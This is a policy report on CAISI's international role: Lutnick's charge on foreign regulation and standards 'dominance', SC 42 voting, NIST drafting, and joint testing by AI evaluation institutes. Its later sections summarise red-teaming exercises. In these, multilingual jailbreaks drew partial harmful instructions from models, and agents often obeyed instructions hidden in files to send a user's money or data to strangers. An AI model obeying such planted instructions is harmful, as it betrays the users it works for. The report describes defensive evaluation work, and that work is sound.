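# CAISI's role in US leadership of international AI standards and in opposing foreign AI regulation

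## What Lutnick told CAISI to do abroad

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing and standards center for artificial intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, which writes guidelines and runs laboratories but does not regulate. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning NIST's US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The duties he gave it included opposing foreign regulation of American technology and helping secure American dominance of international AI standards, which is an unusual role for a technical office.

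Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Five concern testing and security. CAISI is to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards; sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities; assess American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems; and develop testing methods with other federal agencies. The sixth task, which this report calls the charge, is the only one about dealing with other governments.

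### The charge, clause by clause

Lutnick told CAISI first of all to "represent U.S. interests internationally", but he did not define those interests. He also made CAISI industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, so American developers could take a complaint about a foreign rule to the same office that represents the country abroad. The wording leaves open whether CAISI should weigh those complaints against other American interests, such as the benefit of a foreign test that catches a dangerous model.

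The aim of the work is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Read strictly, "burdensome and unnecessary" excludes a foreign rule that costs American firms money but serves a real purpose. The distinction probably matters little, because the statement includes no test of necessity and does not indicate who would apply one. "Technologies" could include cloud services or social media, but Lutnick presumably meant AI, given the office he assigned the task to. The statement names no country or law, but the obvious candidate is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that binds foreign companies placing AI systems or models on the EU market.

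In the second half of the charge, Lutnick told CAISI to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which has long done the agency's work on AI standards, to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". An international standard is a set of rules or guidelines that its drafters agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. "Ensure" is a strong word here, because no single country controls the bodies that approve the standards.

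Lutnick named a partner for CAISI's standards work but none for its work against foreign regulation. He listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence community as agencies for CAISI to coordinate with, but their job is to help with testing. The list is open-ended, but it oddly omits the State Department and the US Trade Representative, which ordinarily argue with foreign governments about their rules.

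### What the AI Safety Institute had wanted abroad

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted. The institute set three goals in its May 2024 strategy: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safety practices, and to support institutions and coordination around AI safety. Its foreign work fell mostly under the third. In April 2024 the United States and Britain had agreed that their institutes would develop tests together, and in November 2024 the American institute helped found an international network of similar institutes. The idea was that governments testing the same models should use compatible methods and be able to rely on each other's results.

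Lutnick kept the testing and changed the purpose of the foreign work. The institute had treated other governments as colleagues on a shared scientific problem. Under his charge, CAISI is also to treat them as competitors over standards and possible sources of costs for American firms. The interest in standards predates both the institute and CAISI. In 2019, during Trump's first term, NIST published a plan for federal engagement in AI standards with US "leadership" in its title. Lutnick's charge uses the more ambitious word "dominance."

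Lutnick also said that national security had for too long been a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that the change would free innovators from such limits. This was a poor description of the old institute, which had issued no binding rules and had tested models by agreement with their developers.

In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the emphasis on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from both domestic and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority. This is a fair reading of the first five tasks, but Carson did not mention the international charge, where CAISI differs most from the old institute. A year later,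 The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* called the renaming "more than cosmetic" and took the loss of the word "safety" as a sign that the administration preferred light-touch rules.

### What CAISI can do, and who else acts abroad

CAISI tests, advises and convenes, and its authority, as The Next Web put it, rests on voluntary cooperation rather than law. Companies choose whether to sign the agreements that give it access to unreleased models. In slides for its advisory committee dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's memoranda of understanding: three with frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models), one with Britain's AI Security Institute and one with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. Such agreements provide for access to models before and after release and confidential sharing of results.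 They also waive terms of service so that CAISI can try to break a model's safeguards. CAISI chairs a federal taskforce on national security testing, whose members come from defense, energy, homeland security, health research and signals intelligence. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for review 30 days before release.

None of this gives CAISI a direct hold on a foreign government. It cannot impose a tariff or negotiate a trade agreement. Those powers lie elsewhere:

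- The State Department conducts diplomacy and leads US delegations to intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency.
- The US Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements, publishes a yearly catalogue of foreign trade barriers, and can open investigations that end in tariffs.
- The International Trade Administration, a bureau of the Commerce Department, helps American exporters and takes up foreign barriers on their behalf.

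CAISI can contribute expertise. A trade official who argues that a foreign testing rule is needless has a better case with CAISI's measurements, and a foreign regulator deciding how to test a model may use a method that CAISI has published. CAISI's part in the first half of the charge is therefore likely to be indirect and hard to see from outside.

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, divides the work similarly. In the plan's pillar on international diplomacy and security, the White House complained that bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had too often pushed burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It gave the State and Commerce Departments the lead in using America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for AI governance that favors innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence.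 That recommendation is addressed to Commerce as a whole. CAISI's own job under this pillar is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

Commerce was also told to organize exports of complete American AI packages, from hardware to applications. The White House wrote on the plan's web page, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". If that is right, and if exports enlarge the American ecosystem, Commerce's export program may do more for American dominance than anything CAISI or ITL can do in a standards committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* likewise puts Commerce at the center of this agenda, with AI trade, export promotion and international standards among its duties.

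### The new name and the 2026 wording

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requirement covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That is broader than the ordinary technical meaning of superintelligence,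 a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

NIST acted quickly. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently within two weeks, since Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used that name on 12 October. In late November, a news item on the center's own page still had "CAISI" in its headline.

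The renaming left CAISI's instructions almost unchanged. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 wording on foreign regulation exactly. The part on standards replaces "AI" with "SI", so CAISI is now to help ensure US dominance of "international SI standards", although the main international committee in the field still has artificial intelligence in its title.

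Another edit to the page was unrelated to Trump's order. In 2025 Lutnick had named ITL as CAISI's partner in two of the six tasks, the charge and the one on voluntary standards. In both places the page now has "NIST staff" instead. This may be tidying, or NIST may no longer want to tie standards work to one laboratory; the wording alone doesn't show which. In March 2026 ITL still described positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" as one of its own aims.

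### Priorities, money and leadership

The March slides are the best evidence of how NIST was handling the two halves of the charge nine months later. They gave CAISI five focus areas: supporting the spread of AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment to support the adoption of US AI, tracking strategic competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of US AI, and protecting US AI from adversaries. The second comes closest to the charge, but in milder and more commercial language. The list does not mention foreign regulation, although a hostile foreign rule would plainly be part of the international environment. It also omits dominance of standards, which was among the aims of ITL.

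CAISI has little money for work abroad. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. That money has to cover model testing, which needs scarce specialists and computing power, before it can pay for staff to attend meetings abroad. Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the government's current capacity as insufficient for the most extreme risks from frontier AI, and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities.

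CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The Next Web reported that Collin Burns lost the director's post in April 2026, after four days, over ties to the AI company Anthropic. Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on 30 June, also became CAISI's acting director and still held both posts in November.

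In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

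Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could change or suppress the center's findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect a center closer to the president to gain prominence and perhaps funding. The arrangement could help or hurt CAISI's work abroad, because foreign officials would have more reason to believe that CAISI speaks for the administration but less reason to accept its measurements as neutral. CAISI was also publishing fewer new measurements. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and the assessment on its page in late November covered GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

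## What dominance of international AI standards would mean

Lutnick did not define dominance of international AI standards, and the phrase could mean different things. Americans could hold the main offices in the committees that write standards, such as the chair, the secretariat and the leadership of working groups. A list of officers would show this. Americans could also supply the drafts that become standards. This is harder to check because it requires comparing the first draft with the published text to see how much survived. Or the rest of the world could adopt American practice, whether or not a formal standard exists. The evidence for that would be in contracts, certificates, regulators' test procedures and the software that developers build on.

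A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It may chair a committee for a decade and get little of its own text into the resulting standards, while a protocol from one of its companies spreads before any committee takes up the subject. One protocol for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, has already spread this way. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting models to outside tools and data, and its main competitors adopted it within a year without waiting for an international standard.

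### How SC 42 makes a standard

Most formal work on general AI standards takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, which each have one vote on the committee's work, and 26 observers, along with more than 800 individual experts.

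ISO and IEC used to have partly separate procedures. ISO/IEC (2026) merged them into a single rulebook, which took effect on 5 October 2026, according to a newsletter from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). A standard goes through these stages:

1. A national body proposes a project, if possible with a first draft, and nominates a project leader. The committee's secretariat and some outside organisations can also propose one. Members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of those in favor must also nominate experts to do the work. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without a reason.
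2. The experts write a working draft.
3. The committee's members comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it until they reach consensus. Consensus here means that no important group keeps up a serious objection, which is less than unanimity.
4. National bodies vote on an enquiry draft. At least 75% of those voting must approve, according to ISO (2026).
5. They vote again on the final draft, with the same threshold, and ISO and IEC publish the standard.

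A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one permitted extension of up to 12 months. Most persuasion happens before the voting. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that members at the October 2024 meeting in Versailles passed every resolution unanimously unless otherwise noted.

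SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, a little over three years after the committee approved the project plan in October 2020. It requires an organisation to set a policy for managing AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and check its own performance, but it does not set a passing score for any model. The committee followed the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, so companies can hire an outside auditor to certify them in much the same way. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports widespread attention from industry and governments, although a count of certificates would be better evidence of adoption.

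### Who holds the offices, and who drafts

If dominance means holding the top offices, the United States already has something close to it. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its creation in 2017, and ISO lists his term as running through 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that represents the United States in ISO, runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee. An ANSI nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair the parent committee from 2027 to 2029, according to a resolution of ISO's management board (2026).

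Officers in these posts influence agendas and schedules, but their nationality is a weak guide to whose interests they will favor. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists Diab's employer as Futurewei Technologies, which began as the American research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. ISO also expects chairs to act neutrally.

Leadership below SC 42's chair and secretariat is spread across many countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed an American as head of one of SC 42's five main working groups, the one on data. Canada, Ireland, Japan and China led the other four. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects, and none was American. Britain held four of the editorships, Germany and France two each, and India, Japan and China one each. That list is old and covers only part of the program, but it shows that SC 42 can have an American chair and secretariat while other countries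 do most of the drafting. SC 42 has since grown considerably. It had 61 projects under way in September 2025 and had published 45 standards by spring 2026, the latter figure according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

The US government does not control the American vote. Experts from companies, universities and agencies work out a national position, which ANSI takes to the committee. Employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel, so American influence depends heavily on whether companies think a standard is worth the expense. In NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, slides from March 2026, ITL described federal agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many". CAISI can therefore contribute to an American proposal, but it can't order ANSI to make one or companies to support it.

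### What NIST contributes

ITL does research before a subject is ready for a standard, sends experts to committees, and produces tools that help organisations apply finished standards. It also coordinates the positions of federal agencies. In the March slides, ITL listed contributions to 14 SC 42 projects or series, on subjects including terminology, synthetic data, reliability and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). It said it was the editor of one of them, a format for reporting AI incidents.

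ITL's most influential text may be its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023 that helps organisations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. The framework never went through a ballot, but NIST explicitly set out to have it incorporated into international standards. NIST has published comparisons between the framework and several international standards, and some standards now cite it. American practice is spreading this way with some help from formal standards, and it began to do so before either CAISI or the AI Safety Institute existed.

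The Biden administration set out a broader approach in NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). The plan's four aims were scientifically sound standards that people would adopt, input from a wide range of countries and groups, an open process based on consensus, and stronger international relationships. NIST sorted subjects by their readiness for standards. It judged terminology, testing methods and the labeling of AI-generated content to be urgent and at least partly ready. Energy measurement needed more science, and techniques for explaining a model's decisions needed much more. ITL still used this ranking in March 2026. The plan's language was far from that of the charge. NIST advised that standards must be seen as neutral, "without favoring specific nations or technology solutions", to spread widely.

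ITL is also trying to get drafts to the committees sooner through a pilot project called "zero drafts". Usually, much of the early writing happens inside a standards body, where only people with the time and money to attend can take part. In the pilot, NIST chooses a subject, publishes a short concept note or outline, and gathers comments in writing and at listening sessions. It then writes a full draft and asks for comments again. NIST submits the revised draft to a standards body through the usual channels, at a more advanced stage than most proposals. The body's members can then change any part of it.

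NIST offered four subjects and took up two: documenting datasets and models, and testing and evaluating AI systems. By summer 2026 it had released drafts on both for public comment, according to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a talk by the head of ITL's AI division (Schlenoff, 2026).

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI made its most visible move on standards on 17 February 2026, when it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with ITL and the National Science Foundation. It has three pillars: helping industry develop agent standards and supporting US leadership in international standards bodies; supporting open-source protocols that developer communities maintain; and researching agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* uses "dominance" to describe America's position in technology,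 but uses the milder "leadership" in the pillar on standards bodies.

CAISI took on agent security and barriers to adoption. It asked the public to submit information on security threats to agents by 9 March, and planned listening sessions from April on what was holding back AI in particular sectors. ITL took on identity, meaning how an agent proves who it is acting for and what it may do. Its concept paper drew more than 600 emails, many advising NIST to build on existing protocols. Schlenoff's next steps were to summarize the comments, write a project description, and eventually produce a practice guide with worked designs.

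GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports another CAISI project, a tool for consulting people in healthcare, finance and education about the obstacles to using agents. The project is useful groundwork, but far from an international standard. Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's international work on AI standards, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems.

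SC 42 was not moving quickly either. In its 2025 plan, the data group expected to work on data management for agents within a year, while the applications group allowed up to three years to identify possible projects on agents. This timetable leaves room for an American proposal.

### Taking a draft on agents to a vote

Suppose ANSI proposes a standard for how an agent identifies itself to another company's systems, starting from a text NIST prepared, and 36 of SC 42's roughly 50 participating members vote for or against while the rest abstain. The proposal needs 24 votes in favor. The United States has one vote, so it needs 23 others, and 13 votes against, each with reasons given, would defeat the proposal. At least four other members voting in favor must also commit experts.

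Those experts then rewrite the text. A European might want a record of each agent's actions that regulators can inspect. A Chinese expert might want the standard to work with a Chinese identity scheme. American companies with rival protocols may well disagree with each other. The project leader, even if American, has to set national positions aside.

If 40 national bodies vote at the enquiry stage, 11 votes against will stop the draft. Each of the EU's 27 member states has a national body, though not all take part in SC 42. European votes alone could therefore defeat a text that Europeans saw as a way around their own AI law. The final draft faces the same threshold. If members accepted the proposal in April 2027, it would have to reach that vote by April 2030, or April 2031 with an extension.

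The United States can improve its chances by preparing a good text, finding partners early and accepting changes. Neither the United States nor China gets extra votes for market share. ANSI has no more votes than a country without a large AI company, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American.

### Is dominance worth seeking?

The argument for dominance has four premises of unequal strength: standards shape markets, early drafters shape standards, government help is decisive, and China will lead if the United States does not.

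Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can entrench its technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad. Trade law lends this some support, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to base their rules on international standards, so a voluntary standard can become part of foreign law. But the effect depends on the kind of standard. A protocol can favor companies whose products already use it. ISO/IEC 42001 describes management procedures that an American, French or Chinese company can adopt equally well, so writing it seems unlikely to win anyone many sales. Their argument is plausible for agent protocols but weak for much of what SC 42 has published so far.

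Early drafters probably have an advantage, because the proposer can supply the first text and nominate the project leader, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. The 36-month limit also discourages members from starting again. But a draft goes through several rounds of comments and two votes with a 75% threshold, and foreign experts can remove whatever made it distinctively American. NIST's zero drafts should eventually allow a test of this advantage, because they are public and anyone will be able to compare them with the published standards. Both drafts were still at the comment stage in summer 2026, so for now the evidence for the advantage comes mostly from how the procedure works.

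Government help clearly matters to some extent. NIST can do measurement research that no single company has reason to pay for, and it can bring competitors together without seeming to favor one of them. Schlenoff quoted Microsoft crediting NIST programs with keeping the United States a leader in international technical discussions, and IBM urging the government to use the Risk Management Framework to influence allies' AI policy. These quotations are weak evidence that the help was decisive, because both companies benefit from the publicly funded work and NIST chose the quotations for its own presentation. The stronger examples also come from ITL. They support paying for more standards experts at NIST, but they are weaker evidence that CAISI should lead. CAISI's particular advantage is its experience testing the most capable models, which could give a future standard on agent security a better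 technical basis than company experts could provide alone.

The most striking numbers support the premise about China. In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational ISO and IEC standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors. If all 29 belonged to SC 42, they would equal more than a quarter of everything it had published or had under way in September 2025.

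The total covers standards in development as well as finished ones, and the sector projects include smart cities, logistics and water management, which have little to do with frontier AI. Leading a project doesn't mean controlling its text. The smart-city project that China leads, for instance, involves experts from 16 countries.

One Chinese-led standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4 on data quality, may already have influence abroad. 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, quotes an official of a state standards institute as saying that EU bodies use it as a technical reference when assessing AI compliance. If the official is right, this is the kind of influence that American advocates of dominance want, although a process for checking data gives Chinese companies no obvious advantage. China is also translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages,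 which could spread Chinese practice without any international vote. It is less certain whether foreigners use Chinese-led standards, and the overseas edition of the party newspaper People's Daily asked this in the title of an article, 人民日报's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026).

China is a serious competitor, but it wouldn't necessarily lead if the United States did less. British, German, French, Japanese and Canadian experts have done much of SC 42's work and would probably take up part of the American share. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement on AI governance may have been more performative than substantive, but argue that China still gains diplomatically from turning up. They want the United States to take part in international forums and shape them. This is a good argument for American participation, but it doesn't establish that the United States needs dominance, since an active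 member with reliable allies could block a Chinese text it disliked.

ANSI advises patience. Its president, Laurie Locascio, was the director of NIST when it published the 2024 plan. In October 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, invited her to argue that sustaining American standards leadership requires "playing the long game", in the words of CSIS's *Standards and Statecraft*. Experts who attend for years learn which objections matter to other delegations and can find partners before a vote. The obvious criticism of this approach is that AI moves too fast for it. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a deadline of October 2026 for publishing an amendment to its standard on AI terminology. NIST describes the amendment as covering generative AI, and the deadline was almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. Supporters of the long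 game can answer that definitions and test methods outlast individual models, and that a country which sends people only when a subject becomes urgent will arrive after the text is written. Fast-moving protocols fit the initiative's open-source pillar better than they fit SC 42.

Talk of dominance makes a patient approach to standards harder. The United States needs a couple of dozen votes from other countries for every new project, and a delegate from Brazil or South Korea has little reason to help another country dominate a shared committee. Such talk also makes it easier for a competitor to present an ordinary American proposal as an attempt at control.

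Defenders of the charge can reply that delegates are mostly technical experts who judge a text on its merits, and that ANSI, which represents the United States in SC 42, is not bound by a commerce secretary's slogans. They can also point out that Chinese officials now openly describe a shift from taking part in AI standards to leading them, and still win support for their projects. But these officials also call the results global public goods, which gives other countries a reason to join in. There is no documented case of an American AI proposal failing because of Lutnick's wording, so the harm may be small. The benefit is also hard to see, because using the word "dominance" wins no votes in SC 42 and American experts could do the same work under the older aim of "leadership".

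## The international network of AI safety institutes

CAISI also works with foreign governments in a smaller and less formal group than SC 42. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began on 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, at a meeting that the US Commerce and State Departments hosted. Its ten members are the government institutes and offices that evaluate AI in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement has four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part.

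The members promised little. All four commitments begin with "We plan" and are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Unlike a treaty, the Network creates no legal duties. It also doesn't hold formal ballots of national standards bodies, which SC 42 does, and its publications are only advice. This lets members move quickly, but a guide ten governments write among themselves probably doesn't count as an international standard under trade law.

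### A new name and two sets of purposes

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. There the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" suited the Trump administration, which had removed the word from CAISI's name six months earlier. But Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in early 2025, so the change may not have been an American demand.

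The American and British governments describe the Network's work differently. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) that CAISI participates to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It linked this aim to Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute said its reasons were building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of a technology that crosses borders.

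Both governments want people to adopt AI and want better measurement, but Britain also wants influence. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the coordinator's role would help the country "shape the global future of AI". In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Cooperation on testing is therefore partly a way for Britain to depend less on American decisions. The American statement, which refers to national values and authoritarian rivals, is more openly competitive.

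### From San Diego to Seoul

The members left San Diego with eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before designing it
- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, since measuring a model's best performance differs from measuring its ordinary use
- check for errors, for example by reading transcripts
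- report each evaluation separately
- state the main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary good practice in measurement, which probably made it easy to accept. But members and companies had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, or what to test first when money is short. They also disagreed about how flexible reporting templates should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how. The members also had no general rule for what to withhold when publishing a method, which can help others check a result but can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

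NIST wrote that the agreement reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which it had recently released for comment as NIST AI 800-2. The claim of influence looks fair. The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The members wrote that the guide builds on existing work, "most notably" the NIST draft. They drew on the draft for three principles of test design: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be manageable. They also referred readers to it for more detail on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks.

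Within about half a year, a CAISI draft had become a main source for a guide that ten governments support, whereas SC 42 allows three years for a standard. The draft's influence is better evidence that early drafters have an advantage than anything NIST's zero drafts have yet provided. But the other members changed the American text. They aimed the guide at third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test other people's models), used "capability elicitation" in place of NIST's "performance optimisation", and recommended British and Singaporean testing software. They also pointed out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a company could use partly American methods to meet a European requirement.

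The guide covers only existing tests that software grades automatically. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves most of the detail on testing agents to other publications, including the NIST draft. The omitted topics include much of what governments most want to know about frontier models.

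UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France on open questions about testing whole systems, deciding what to disclose and setting priorities. Canada's institute recommended being open about methods but withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. The network's members plan to write further guidance, particularly on agents.

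### Three joint tests, and the missing American team

The Network ran its joint exercises mainly to improve testing methods, and the scores matter less than what the teams learned about measurement. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in October and November 2024, which they described in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, on a set of school mathematics problems. Their first scores differed by more than five percentage points.

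The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and the American institute's 96.4%.

A reading test that included unanswerable questions produced a larger gap. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The teams had made different but defensible choices, which moved the result by almost ten points.

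Singapore led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold across languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues describe how the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, models gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. The main results came from one run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

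The members then tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. In one kind of task, an agent had to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, counted a pass if the hidden instruction failed, and a fail if the agent refused the harmless request or carried out any part of the hidden instruction.

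UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents had a pass rate of only about 40% in English. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language, while the highest rates in the earlier conversational tests were about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. British, EU and Australian teams ran the cyber tests, where faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so these faults may explain some of the low scores.

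The reports on the language and agent exercises list nine participants, every member of the network except the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, but this is hard to reconcile with the reports themselves. The absence began before Lutnick's charge. The Australian government's report on the language exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), is dated 10 February 2025, four months before he created CAISI. The agent results came out on 17 July 2025, six weeks after his announcement, so much of that work was probably done before it. The American team may have stayed away because of the change of administration, a staff shortage or something else, but the reports give no reason.

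CAISI later hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied much of the basis for the Network's guide, so it had not abandoned the Network. But while the American team was absent, the other members gained practical experience testing in different languages and working with each other's code.

### Working with governments outside the Network

In September and October 2025, the United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that provide for CAISI to work with each country's AI institute. The British partnership is older and has produced the most visible joint work. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, CAISI and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

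The institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, which asked models to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark.

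Shortly before the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the United States cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that delegates discussed exempting a limited number of trusted partners and raised the idea mainly with Lutnick. President Emmanuel Macron of France planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). While Lutnick negotiated abroad, CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

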